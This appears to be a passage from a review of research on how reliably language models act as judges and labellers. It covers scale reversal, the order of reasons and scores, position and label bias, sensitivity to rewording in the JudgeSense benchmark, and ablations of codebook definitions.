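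A rubric's numbers are arbitrary in principle. If "5 = Excellent" becomes "1 = Excellent", a judge should still give the top rating to the same texts, now written as 1 instead of 5. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the scales for seven judges on five benchmarks. They converted the reversed scores back (on a 5-point scale, by subtracting them from 6) and compared them with the originals. They also ran the original prompt twice to measure how well the scores agreed between identical runs.

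Measured against that baseline, reversing the scale affected Gemma-4-31B more than GPT-5.4 on SummEval. Gemma repeated its own rating 98% of the time when nothing changed, but gave the same rating under both directions for only 81% of items, a drop of 17 percentage points. GPT-5.4 dropped only about 4 points, from 86% to 82%. Without the baseline, the two judges would look equally stable. Across all judges and benchmarks, reversal reduced agreement below the repeat baseline in 34 of 35 cases, by more than 2 points in 30 of them. Kim and colleagues recommend averaging the ratings from the two directions.

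Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, found smaller but widespread effects in ten frontier models. Each model labelled 200 sentences from film reviews on five levels of sentiment, after seeing 25 solved examples. At temperature zero, reversing the numbers changed 8.5% to 19.5% of the labels. Wang and colleagues attribute all of these changes to the reversal because they assume that a model always gives the same answers at temperature zero, which isn't reliably true. Their test at temperature 0.7 is more reliable because it includes repeated runs. GPT-5.4 changed 10% of its labels when the scale was reversed and 5% when the same prompt was run again. For DeepSeek V4 Flash the figures were 14.5% and 13%, too close to tell apart. In six of the ten models, reversing the scale clearly changed more labels than repeating the prompt did.

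In this test, the reversed list was still numbered from 1 to 5, so "Very positive" changed from 5 to 1 and also moved from the last line to the first. The result therefore combines the effects of changing the label's number and its position. Xu and colleagues avoided this by rotating the lines without renumbering them.

*Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) tested other changes to the scale while keeping the rest of the prompt fixed. Its 16 scales had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, allowed either whole numbers or decimals, and were either centred on zero (such as −2 to +2) or not (such as 1 to 5). Five models used them to rate the political leaning of news sentences, the sentiment of film reviews and the toxicity of online comments.

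To compare scales, Jo and colleagues converted each score *r* on a scale from *a* to *b* to a value between 0 and 1, using (*r* − *a*) / (*b* − *a*). They then compared pairs of scales that differed in only one feature. Depending on the feature, the converted score moved by an average of 0.085 to 0.098, and 18% to 20% of texts moved to a different third of the scale.

Some of that movement can happen even when the model judges consistently. A comment rated "slightly toxic" gets a 2 on the 5-point scale, which converts to 0.25 and falls in the lowest third. The 3-point scale has no such level, so the model has to choose between "not toxic" and "moderately toxic". If it chooses the second, the comment moves to the middle third although the model's judgement hasn't changed. Neither measure subtracts disagreement between repeated runs of the same prompt, and the three open models ran at temperature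 1.

The comparison between scales with and without negative numbers avoids the problem of missing levels and showed the largest effect in the study. On decimal scales without negative numbers, 12% to 22% of comments fell in the most toxic third, compared with 47% to 52% on decimal scales centred on zero. The models seem to have treated zero as "not toxic", even though the prompt told them to give non-toxic text the lowest score. Jo and colleagues recommend avoiding negative numbers for a quality that ranges from absent to strong. Gratitude is such a quality, so a scale from −2 to +2 would be a poor choice for the letters.

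Toxicity ratings were the most sensitive overall, with 29% to 40% of comments changing category, compared with 8% to 10% of film reviews. Adding a detailed rubric made almost no difference, so vague criteria don't seem to be the cause. More reasoning helped only slightly. Rankings may change less than scores. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) found that different score formats shifted the level of the ratings, but the rankings stayed highly correlated.

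### Reasons before or after the score

A score can depend on the model's explanation only if the explanation comes first. Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, tested this on 25 sets of AI-written dialogues, which GPT models rated from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems). In one format, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 3.26 when it gave the score first and 5.34 when it gave its reasons first. The November 2023 version showed almost no difference, at 7.69 and 7.54.

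The study suggested that giving reasons first might lead to a more thorough evaluation, but it didn't compare any scores with human ones, so the higher scores could equally have been too harsh. The format also included the instruction to "point out the issues", so a model that gave its reasons first had just listed faults when it chose the score.

In later work, asking for reasons before the score didn't always produce better ratings. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model agreed better with human annotations when it gave the score before the explanation. This order also cut the output from about 150 tokens to 10 per rating, since the researchers needed only the score.

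In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had two model judges decide whether medical and scientific answers met particular criteria. Giving the verdict before the critique produced the highest accuracy in five of eight settings. It also made the judges more likely to accept an answer, which fits the 2024 finding that GPT-4 was harsher when it gave reasons first. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge can write a mistaken critique and then follow it. However, they used the majority vote of three stronger models as the correct verdict, so accuracy here means agreement with that vote.

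They also trained small models on the verdicts, and the verdict-first format gave the best average result in 12 of 16 comparisons. Some of the margins were tiny. In one comparison, the scores were 0.261 and 0.260, with standard deviations of 0.010 and 0.005 between runs.

In contrast, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* found that when judges had to choose between two answers without explaining themselves first, their choices became less consistent with each other and with their separate scores. Consistency fell sharply for weaker models such as Qwen3-30B, but stronger ones such as DeepSeek-V3 stayed about as consistent or even improved on the harder set. The disagreement may arise because comparing two long answers involves more steps than checking one criterion, or because this study measured consistency instead of accuracy.

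Asking for reasons first doesn't remove the other order effects. In Xu and colleagues' study of rubric lines, the judges wrote detailed feedback before every score and still favoured particular lines.

### Separating order from labels

When a language model judges two answers, it may favour one because of its position. The usual check is to swap the answers and see whether the same one wins. The direction of any position preference depends on the judge. In *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, one model favoured the second position on all three tasks, another had almost no preference, and a third favoured different positions depending on the task.

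A simple swap can leave the cause unclear. If the first answer is always called B and the second C, a preference for B could be a preference for the letter or for the position. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, separated the two with a full factorial design, which tests every combination of the features. They showed GPT-4 three sets of items, such as countries, and asked which of the last two was closer to the first. Five features had two versions each:

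- which of the two sets came first
- which of the two labels came first
- whether the labels were letters (A, B, C) or symbols (#, %, *)
- whether the question asked for the closer or the farther set
- whether the model had to explain its answer

This gives 2⁵ = 32 prompts for each of 180 triplets. The items were random, so a model with no bias would choose each position and each label half the time. GPT-4 chose the first option in 63% of cases. With letters, it chose the first option 54% of the time and the label B 74% of the time. With symbols, it chose the first option 73% of the time and the label % 54% of the time. If each arrangement had about the same number of answers, those averages imply the following shares:

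| Labels | Choice measured | When that label comes first | When it comes second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | B over C | 78% | 71% |
| Symbols | % over * | 78% | 31% |

Testing only the natural order would show the same 78% preference with both kinds of label. The second column shows that the preference mostly follows the letter B when the labels are letters, and the first position when they are symbols. Replacing letters with symbols would therefore have reduced the bias toward B and strengthened the bias toward the first position.

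Testing prompt features in combination also shows when one changes the effect of another. The preference for the first option fell from 68% to 58% when the prompt asked for an explanation, and from 70% to 56% when it asked for the farther set instead of the closer one. In a second experiment, telling GPT-4 that the order and labels were random made almost no difference.

Taking the majority answer over all 32 prompts brought the choice between the two sets to 50%. A balanced design should produce this result, because each set appears equally often in each position and with each label, but random choices would produce it too. Brucks and Toubia therefore ran a separate check with single words and a rough computer measure of similarity. Combining the prompts also improved accuracy in that check.

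The study's design has lasting value, but its percentages come from the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and are weak evidence about current models. Even at the time, they didn't carry over well to other models, since asking GPT-3 for an explanation increased its preference for the first option.

In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) had five open models compare pairs of answers in both orders under each of three rubric wordings. Under the standard wording, the models were to choose the better answer. Under the strict wording, any material error should make an answer lose, and under the "evidence-first" wording, the models were to check the facts internally before choosing. The models could output only A or B, so they could not write out that check. When the answers were swapped, the researchers converted *p*, the probability of choosing the answer shown first, to 1 −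 *p*, the probability of choosing the original first answer, so that all six conditions could be compared.

This design could show whether a stricter rubric weakens the preference for a position, but Ba and colleagues don't report separate effects for order and wording. They used the six conditions to help predict which of the panel's majority verdicts were wrong. Their model estimates how much each condition shifts the judges' log-odds, the logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*), so the same shift changes the probability *p* most when the decision is close.

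On LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 answer pairs, the judges' majority verdict was wrong 37% of the time. Among the half of the test pairs with the lowest risk scores, it was wrong 24% of the time, compared with 26.5% for the best simpler method. The risk score also uses the judges' uncertainty and their disagreement with one another, so it is unknown how much order and wording contributed to this improvement.

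## The same request in different words

In a paraphrase test, a model rates the same texts under two instructions that are supposed to mean the same thing, and researchers count the ratings that change. Unlike reversing the scale or reordering the criteria, paraphrasing changes neither the task nor the form the rater fills in, so a careful rater should give the same ratings both times.

The count on its own is misleading, because repeat agreement is often imperfect. A judge that changes 15 of 100 labels under a new wording may change just as many when it gets the identical prompt again. A paraphrase test therefore needs a repeat arm, in which the researchers run each wording a second time on the same texts. (Tests of competing definitions need a further baseline, the paraphrase floor, for labels that change when a definition is reworded but its rule stays the same.)

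### The design of JudgeSense

Bellibatlu and colleagues built their benchmark, JudgeSense, around this comparison. It has 880 items in four tasks, all taken from collections that people had already labelled.

| Task | Items | What the judge decides |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 250 statements | Whether the statement is correct, yes or no |
| Coherence | 250 news summaries | A rating from 1 to 5 |
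| Relevance | 250 pairs of passages about COVID-19 | Which passage is more relevant to a query |
| Preference | 130 pairs of chatbot replies | Which reply is better |

Each task has five instruction templates, and each item appears under two of them. One factuality template reads, "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." Another reads, "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO." The statement is identical in both prompts. For factuality and coherence, the item always comes last, so instruction placement can't explain the results on those tasks. Some relevance templates put the query near the start and others near the middle, so its position can change along with the wording.

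The 25 judges come from eight companies, including Alibaba, Anthropic, Google and Meta but not OpenAI, and all but one ran at temperature zero. Each judge answered each item four times, twice under each wording. The main measure is the agreement between the two wordings minus the average agreement between repeats of the same wording. If a judge gives the same answer to 80% of items across wordings and to 95% when the wording is repeated, rewording lowers its agreement by 0.15.

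### How much agreement rewording costs

| Task | Judges included | Average loss | Average loss without the exclusion | Clearly above 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 19 | 0.181 | 0.158 | Yes |
| Factuality | 24 | 0.057 | 0.057 | Yes |
| Preference | 20 | 0.045 | 0.042 | No |
| Relevance | 24 | 0.034 | 0.039 | No |

The main averages exclude any judge whose repeat agreement on the task fell below 0.90, for a reason shown in the algebra below. Excluding these judges raises the largest loss and lowers the smallest, but doesn't change any conclusion.

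The last column depends on how one counts the judges. Seven of the 25 come from Alibaba. Models from one company share training data and methods, so a phrase that distorts one model's ratings will probably distort the others' too. Treating their results as independent therefore makes the average look more precise than it is. To account for this, Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped the judges by the company that trained them, which made the standard errors 1.4 to 1.6 times larger. They also declared any loss below 0.02 too small to matter in practice, but only after seeing the first judge's results.

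When every judge is counted as independent, the losses on all four tasks clearly exceed 0.02. Only the losses on coherence and factuality still do when the judges are grouped by company. Preference narrowly fails the test, with a *p*-value of 0.04 before correcting for running four tests and about 0.08 after, and relevance fails by a wide margin.

Results for single judges are even less precise. In 36 of the 87 combinations of judge and task that passed the exclusion, the test was too weak to reliably detect a loss as small as the one measured. Ranking judges by their stability on relevance or preference would therefore mean little. The judges differ clearly on coherence, with losses from 0.062 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 0.332 for Llama 3.1 8B. Using a larger model doesn't reliably reduce the loss. For Qwen3, the loss on relevance was 0.032 with 8 billion parameters, 0.004 with 14 billion and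 0.036 with 32 billion.

### The width of the scale

Agreement fell about three times as much for coherence as for factuality. Coherence may be harder to judge consistently, or the drop may be larger only because a judge with five possible answers has more ways to change its answer than a judge with two.

To separate these explanations, Bellibatlu and colleagues converted ratings of 4 and 5 to "high" and the rest to "low", then recalculated the loss. It fell from 0.181 to 0.074, so the width of the scale accounts for nearly three fifths of the effect, though a different cutoff would have given a different share. The remaining loss is still the largest of the four, at about 1.3 times the loss on factuality.

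The median judge gave the same coherence rating on the full scale under both wordings for 76% of summaries. Its quadratic weighted kappa was still 0.82, because most of the ratings that changed did so by one point. These small changes matter most to someone who keeps only the summaries rated 4 or higher.

Yes-or-no questions can make a judge look more stable than it is. Suppose a new wording lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.60. At temperature zero the judge still answers "yes", and the test records perfect agreement. On a five-point scale, a shift of the same size could turn a 4 into a 3. The design therefore can't show whether the losses on relevance and preference are small because judges choose consistently between two passages or replies, or because a two-way choice hides most of the variation in their judgments.

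Coherence was also the task on which the judges agreed least with the human annotators. The best judge gave the same rating as the annotators for 45% of summaries, compared with 35% for answering 4 every time. None of the five coherence templates defines coherence, which may partly explain the low agreement.

### Why a noisy judge can look stable

A short derivation shows what the main measure captures. For one item, let *p*ₖ be the probability that the judge gives answer *k* under the first wording, and *q*ₖ the probability under the second. If the runs are independent, the chances that two answers match are:

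- Σ*p*ₖ² for two runs of the first wording
- Σ*q*ₖ² for two runs of the second wording
- Σ*p*ₖ*q*ₖ for one run of each

Here Σ means a sum over all the possible answers. Repeat agreement is the average of the first two quantities, so the expected difference is

Σ*p*ₖ*q*ₖ − ½(Σ*p*ₖ² + Σ*q*ₖ²) = −½ Σ(*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ)²

The two sides are equal because (*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ)² expands to *p*ₖ² − 2*p*ₖ*q*ₖ + *q*ₖ². The expected difference is minus half the sum of the squared gaps between the two answer distributions.

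For example, a judge might answer "yes" with probability 0.9 under the first wording and 0.7 under the second, and "no" otherwise. Two runs of the first wording then match with probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, and two runs of the second with probability 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, so the average repeat agreement is 0.70. A run of the first wording matches a run of the second with probability 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66. The difference is 0.66 − 0.70 = −0.04, and the formula gives the same result, −½(0.2² + 0.2²) = −0.04.

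Both wordings have to be repeated, because otherwise the result would depend on which one was chosen. If only the first were repeated, the difference would be 0.66 − 0.82 = −0.16. If only the second were, it would be 0.66 − 0.58 = +0.08, as if rewording the prompt made the judge more consistent.

Bellibatlu and colleagues put little weight on showing that a loss differs from zero because, by the formula, the expected difference is zero only if the two wordings produce exactly the same probabilities. That hardly ever happens, so with enough data almost any rewording will show a statistically significant loss. It is more useful to check whether the loss is large enough to matter, using a threshold such as 0.02.

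Because the gaps are squared, moderate shifts in a noisy judge look tiny. Suppose a new wording lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.6 to 0.4. If the judge draws its answers at random from those probabilities, the expected difference is only −0.04. If it always gives the more probable answer, as it should at temperature zero, the same shift changes its answer from "yes" to "no" every time, and the difference is −1.

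The coherence results contain real cases of this:

| Judge | Agreement, same wording | Agreement, two wordings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.000 | 0.668 | −0.332 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.902 | 0.840 | −0.062 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.670 | 0.616 | −0.054 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, called directly | 0.998 | 0.792 | −0.206 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, run through agent software | 0.684 | 0.560 | −0.124 |

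DeepSeek V4 Flash's ratings under the two wordings matched for only 62% of summaries, a smaller share than Llama's. The last column still makes it look as stable as Gemini 3.7 Flash and far more stable than Llama, because its repeat agreement was already so low that rewording could hardly lower it much further. The main averages therefore leave out judges with repeat agreement below 0.90.

The two rows for Claude Haiku 4.5 come from the same model, summaries and wordings. The agent software sent the items in batches of fifty and gave the researchers no control over temperature. Both kinds of agreement fell, but repeat agreement fell further, so the measured effect of rewording shrank by 40% even though the ratings became much less reproducible. In an early pilot, a wrongly configured decoding setting had lowered repeat agreement to 0.864 and hidden the whole effect, and the output showed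 no sign of the mistake.

The raw agreement between two wordings includes every source of change, so it is the right measure for someone who rates each text once. Measuring the effect of wording alone requires the difference, which is reliable only when repeat agreement is high. Averaging many runs of a noisy judge doesn't remove the effect of wording. In the worked example, the share of "yes" answers would settle near 90% under one wording and 70% under the other, even though the difference in agreement is only −0.04.

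### The withdrawn first version

Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of the benchmark after reviewers found serious faults. Its 75 items were written into the program's source code, although the paper described them as coming from published benchmarks. The correct answer also came first in every comparison of two answers, so a judge that always answered "A" looked perfectly stable and perfectly accurate.

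One factuality template also reversed the question. It asked whether a response contained errors, so "no" meant the response was accurate, while the other templates used "yes" for that. A judge that was right both times therefore gave opposite answers, and the benchmark recorded a contradiction. The error was noticed because it raised every judge's apparent rate of changed verdicts by nearly the same amount, whereas real sensitivity to wording would vary from model to model.

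The first version tested only three judges and concluded that the task matters more than the choice of judge. It reached that conclusion because all three were Anthropic models that resembled one another. The conclusion did not hold with 25 judges. On coherence, the gap between the most and least sensitive judges was 0.270, whereas the median judge's losses on the four tasks differed by 0.146.

The rebuilt benchmark presents every pair of answers in both orders and requests the same labels in the same direction. A program checked the form of the templates, but no independent person or model has judged whether the instructions in each of the 40 pairs mean the same thing. Most plainly seem to, but one coherence template refers to the score the text "deserves", which judges might read as a request to rate overall quality. If they do, some of the coherence loss would be a reasonable response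 to a slightly different question. The data can't show whether this happened, because each item appears under only one pair of templates, so a difference between two templates could equally be a difference between the items they were used with.

### Smaller tests, larger changes

Some other tests found bigger effects, but they changed more than the wording or had no matching comparison in which the prompt stayed the same. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each choose between two answers to ten questions, 20 times per question under each of two prompts. The majority verdict differed between the prompts in 5 of the 20 model-question pairs.

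Noise alone should produce fewer reversals than that. In the main experiment, which covered 29 questions, the majority of 20 runs matched the majority of all 50 runs about 97% of the time, so two majority votes under the same prompt should disagree in roughly one case in 20. (Single runs were less reliable. On average, 13.6% of them went against the majority, which includes any effect of answer order because the order varied at random.) The estimate of five reversals in 20 cases is still very imprecise, and is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 49%.

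The second prompt also added step-by-step instructions, so the test compared two procedures as well as two phrasings. Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, whereas JudgeSense kept only pairs on which the human voters had a clear favourite for its preference task. A new wording should change a verdict most easily when the two options are nearly tied, which may be why Yagubyan found a quarter of the verdicts reversed and JudgeSense found an average loss of 0.045.

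Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, made a smaller edit by removing the list of valid scores from a prompt for rating how complete a summary is. On average across their datasets and judges, about 30% of the scores moved by one point. They still call their system highly robust, partly because one judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the human score under both prompts or neither for 439 of 495 items (88.7%).

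That second figure comes from a forgiving test. If the human score is 5 and the judge's score drops from 4 to 3, the judge is wrong both times, so the item counts as consistent. The comparison also didn't include repeat runs of the same prompt, so some of the 30% may be noise. The fair comparison is with the raw agreement in JudgeSense, where the median judge changed 24% of its coherence ratings under a new wording. The two studies found similar amounts of change but described them very differently.

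Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *AgentJudgeBench*, compared two prompts for having one model judge whether another had called the right software tools in the right order. The structured prompt required separate scores on four criteria in a fixed format, and the other was free-form. The structured prompt brought Qwen3-32B's scores 4.8 to 6.5 percentage points closer to a program's scores. When QwQ-32B judged a different model's output, the gain was 3.9 points on easy requests and 2.4 on medium ones, but the structured prompt did 0.8 points worse on hard ones.

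This is evidence about format and accuracy, since the two prompts weren't paraphrases and the measure doesn't count changed labels. The same study also tested changing one rule in the prompt, the default score for a judge to give when it has no correct answer to compare with. Lowering the default from 1 to 0.5 improved agreement with the program by 5.6 points on hard requests for the weakest model's output, but by 1 point or less for the output of the three strongest models. A rule for doubtful cases probably matters most when many of the outputs being judged don't deserve full marks.

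### A reliable rating that depends on the template

Tian (2026), in *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models*, had seven open models rate "a human" and "an AI system" from 1 to 7 on eight attributes, such as creativity and trustworthiness, without giving them any texts to judge. Each prompt used one of four templates, in English or Chinese, and the models answered it five or eight times at temperature 0.7.

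The median reliability of a single rating was 0.93. This number is an intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between prompts rather than between repeats of one prompt. But when Tian subtracted the human ratings from the AI ratings, the average correlation of these differences between templates was only 0.53.

One of the two numbers is about single ratings, and the other is about differences between ratings. The 0.93 also treats each template as a separate prompt, so a model whose ratings depended heavily on the wording could still score well on it. A better comparison is the correlation between the same differences calculated from the odd-numbered repeats and from the even-numbered ones, which was 0.98. Repeating the prompts therefore barely changed the pattern of differences, while changing the template changed it a great deal.

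The wording could even reverse a conclusion. Under one template, the models rated humans as morally sounder than AI systems by 0.75 points, while under another they rated AI systems as morally sounder by 0.91. Larger differences were more consistent across templates. The models rated humans as more creative and more intrinsically valuable under three of the four templates, but not clearly under the fourth.

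The fourth template is somewhat suspect. In English it called a human "it", and in both languages it produced the most unusable answers. It also agreed least with the others, with correlations of 0.34 to 0.54. But even the two templates that agreed most had a correlation of only 0.73, so the fourth template doesn't explain all of the disagreement. The result also isn't a good guide to the size of the effect in text labelling, because several of the models were small and none was given a text or a definition on which to base its answer.

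### Evidence that wording hardly matters

Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer tried much more extreme rewordings. Their *GPT as a measurement tool* found that labels hardly depended on the exact prompt. Hong and colleagues report that the test used 100 versions of one attribute-rating prompt, from a 32-word telegraphic instruction to 563 words of Shakespearean prose. The rewordings had minimal effect on the measured correlations.

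Hong and colleagues suggest that the test changed only the language around the task, not the procedure for reaching a rating. Their own customised prompt for predicting baseball fans' ratings did change the procedure, but brought only the small gains described earlier. The comments themselves mattered far more. Predicted ratings were within one point of the fan's for 83% to 86% of clearly positive comments and 42% to 44% of comments about problems such as parking or queues.

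Correlation also ignores any shift that is the same for every text. The 100 wordings are therefore good evidence that rephrasing needn't change the order of the texts, but weaker evidence that the ratings themselves don't change. JudgeSense counts exact matches, so it detects small changes that a correlation can miss.

That doesn't fully reconcile the findings, because Tian's 0.53 is also a correlation. It probably matters that Tian's figure compares differences between ratings, since a small change in one of two similar ratings is large relative to the difference between them. Ratings may also depend less on phrasing when the model has something definite to rate. To find out, researchers could run the same 100 wordings several times each and report exact agreement and mean shift alongside the correlation.

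In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection, that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from how researchers score the answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, each with 12 prompt templates, and usually scored the answers in two ways. The conventional way was to compare the probabilities of the answer options or search the output for a fixed format. In the other, a language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

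Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, had a standard deviation across templates of 0.28 with conventional scoring and 0.005 with the language-model judge. The ranking of four open models was also much steadier with the judge, and the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, where the conventional program could recognise equivalent expressions, both methods gave a correlation of about 0.96. Good scoring removed most of the apparent sensitivity on both tasks, whether or not a language model did the scoring.

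On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, using the judge raised the rank correlation for the same four open models only from 0.15 to 0.50. Hua and colleagues also had people check answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. They take this as a sign of stability, but for the other 27%, whether the model answered correctly varied between templates. The study didn't run the same prompt repeatedly for comparison, so it isn't possible to say how many of these changes the templates caused.

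This work doesn't show that judges are insensitive to wording. Hua and colleagues reworded the questions for the models under test, not the instructions for the judge, and they gave the judge the correct answer. Deciding whether two answers match is much easier than deciding how coherent a summary is. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that if using a judge makes a benchmark less sensitive to wording, someone still has to measure how sensitive the judge itself is.

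The objection does apply to part of JudgeSense, which counts an unreadable answer as a disagreement. On relevance, excluding refusals, 9% of Gemma 4 31B's answers were unreadable, as were 22% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Sonnet's rate was 33% under one wording and 12% under the other, so its apparent loss of 0.158 is weak evidence about its judgement. On coherence, where the benchmark found its largest effect, no judge's rate exceeded 1%, so faulty reading of the answers can't explain that effect.

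### Judges of safety and harm

None of these tests had a judge decide whether a text was safe or harmful. Bellibatlu and colleagues point to one that did, by Weng, Feng and Xie (2026). It applies the same correction to safety rubrics, counting changed verdicts only where they exceed the judge's own variation between identical runs.

A judge may refuse to give a safety rating, a problem that rarely arises with coherence ratings. The relevance task in JudgeSense shows a milder form of this problem because its passages are medical. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 25% of the requests, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5% and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. Because Sonnet's refused answers are unknown, its agreement between the two wordings could be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.75.

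A new wording can change whether the judge answers, so dropping the refused items would hide part of the wording's effect. The refused texts are also unlikely to be a random sample. Counting each refusal as a changed verdict would be wrong too, because the judge gave no verdict. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore report refusals separately, including the share of items refused under only one of the two wordings. For a judge of harmful content, that share could matter as much as the changed labels, because the texts most likely to go unrated are the ones the judge is meant to detect.

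## Leaving the definition out or cutting it short

An ablation, unlike a paraphrase, removes content from a prompt. Researchers delete one part, have the model rate the same texts again and attribute any difference in the ratings to the missing part.

Changed ratings are harder to interpret when the definition is cut or left out than when the prompt is only paraphrased. If a paraphrase moves a letter's gratitude rating from 1 to 3, at least one of the two ratings is probably wrong. If the rating moves because someone deleted the sentence saying that mere pleasure doesn't count as gratitude, both ratings may be right, since the two prompts define gratitude differently.

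### What the model uses instead

If a prompt names a construct without defining it, the model has to rely on the meaning it learned in training. Halterman and Keith (2025) point out in *Codebook LLMs* that this meaning may differ from the researcher's. For example, the Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, excludes labour strikes from its category "protest", while CAMEO, a coding scheme for political events, includes them. A model given only the word "protest" has no way to determine which definition to apply.

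Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tried to measure how much the learned meaning matters. They asked nine models to explain in their own words what makes content toxic (or hateful, or offensive, depending on the dataset), then used text-similarity software to compare each explanation with the definition behind the human labels. Within a dataset, models whose explanations were closer to the definition tended to label more accurately (partial correlation of 0.41 over 54 pairs of model and dataset). Whether a model had memorised the texts didn't predict its accuracy.

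Adding definitions, solved examples or automatically improved prompts corrected only 34.8% of the labels that models got wrong when they had just the name of the task. These were yes-or-no tasks, in which any change to a wrong label corrects it, so nearly two thirds of the wrong labels stayed the same. In some of these cases the human label may be wrong, and a better prompt shouldn't make the model match it.

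A better model doesn't fix an incomplete definition either. *Codebook LLMs* is about models that misapply a definition, whereas *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) is about definitions that are incomplete. It argues that a more accurate model given an incomplete definition produces results that vary less but are still biased. If the gratitude prompt doesn't exclude pleasure at a good outcome, a more capable model may just be more consistent in counting happy letters as grateful.

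### Three codebooks from economics experiments

Çelebi and Penczynski (2026), in *Much Ado about Prompting*, ran a large ablation on recent models. They took three codebooks that economists had written for human annotators of messages between players in experimental games:

- **Promises.** Does a player in a public goods game make a promise, or is it empty talk? (1,494 statements)
- **Voting game.** How many steps of strategic reasoning does a message show, from 0 to 3? (493 messages)
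- **Coordination games.** The same question, on a scale from 0 to 5. (851 messages)

The second and third codebooks use level-*k* theory, in which a level-0 player doesn't reason about others, a level-1 player responds to level-0 players, a level-2 player responds to level-1 players, and so on. Most people know what a promise is, but few outside behavioural game theory could assign these levels from the name alone.

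Çelebi and Penczynski divided each codebook into classification instructions, a description of the experiment, the theory (for the two strategic tasks) and worked examples. The full classification instructions typically gave 6 to 15 bullet points per category, with inclusion rules and edge cases. The short version was a single sentence, such as a request to classify the level of strategic thinking as 0, 1, 2 or 3. The description and the theory each appeared in full, at a little over half length, at a little over a quarter, or not at all. Combining these versions gives 2 × 4 = 8 prompts for promises and 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 for each strategic task. Including the tests of examples, reasoning and presentation, the study made about 703,000 requests to four models.

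The table shows the percentage of correct labels with the one-line prompt and with the full codebook, in both cases without examples.

| Model | Promises | Voting game | Coordination games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 73.2 → 74.2 | 47.4 → 81.3 | 49.6 → 81.0 |
| GPT 5.4-nano | 60.9 → 64.3 | 52.5 → 70.2 | 53.1 → 68.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 70.5 → 66.2 | 50.1 → 83.0 | 43.6 → 74.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 64.1 → 63.3 | 53.1 → 70.8 | 38.8 → 64.4 |

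Including the codebook raised GPT 5.4's accuracy by 34 points in the voting game and by 1 point in promise detection. Çelebi and Penczynski call promise detection "recognition-heavy", because the model can match the word to a concept it already has, and the strategic tasks "learning-heavy", because the prompt has to supply the concept.

Model size hardly helped in the voting game when the definition was missing. With one line of instructions, GPT 5.4 scored 47.4%, while the much smaller Qwen 9B scored 53.1%. Adding the codebook raised the scores of the two larger models by about 33 points and those of the two smaller models by about 18.

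Those gains come from the whole codebook, and comparing the 32 prompts helps show which parts mattered. In the voting game, adding the theory and the description of the experiment to the full classification instructions made little difference to the two larger models. With only the one-line instruction, adding just the theory helped a lot. Adding just the description helped slightly or did harm, but the description became useful when the theory was also included. The two smaller models did best with full instructions and little or no other material, so a long prompt can contain more than a small model uses well.

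The accuracy figures are probably higher than they would be on the full set of items, because Çelebi and Penczynski kept only those on which two annotators had independently agreed, which removed many of the hard ones. For promises, the annotators' agreement before they resolved their differences was 0.48 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The study's main finding is that a codebook used as a prompt reaches 82–88% agreement with people, but only GPT 5.4 did so on all three tasks, and only with the worked examples included. With the same complete codebook, GPT 5.4-nano got 72.0% on promises and Qwen 9B got 68.2% on the coordination games.

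### Examples and reasoning as substitutes

Examples or extra reasoning might make up for a missing definition. The next table gives GPT 5.4's accuracy for each combination. The figures for reasoning, and for one line with examples, were calculated from the differences that Çelebi and Penczynski report, so they may be off by 0.1.

| Prompt | Promises | Voting game | Coordination games |
|---|---|---|---|
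| One line | 73.2 | 47.4 | 49.6 |
| One line, with reasoning | 82.7 | 35.9 | 69.3 |
| One line, with examples | 89.8 | 84.8 | 70.0 |
| Codebook | 74.2 | 81.3 | 81.0 |
| Codebook, with reasoning | 73.0 | 82.5 | 81.0 |
| Codebook, with examples | 88.2 | 84.0 | 81.7 |

In the voting game, 13 examples worked about as well as the whole codebook, and using both was no better than using either alone. In the coordination games, the codebook worked much better than the examples, perhaps because there were only five examples for a scale from 0 to 5.

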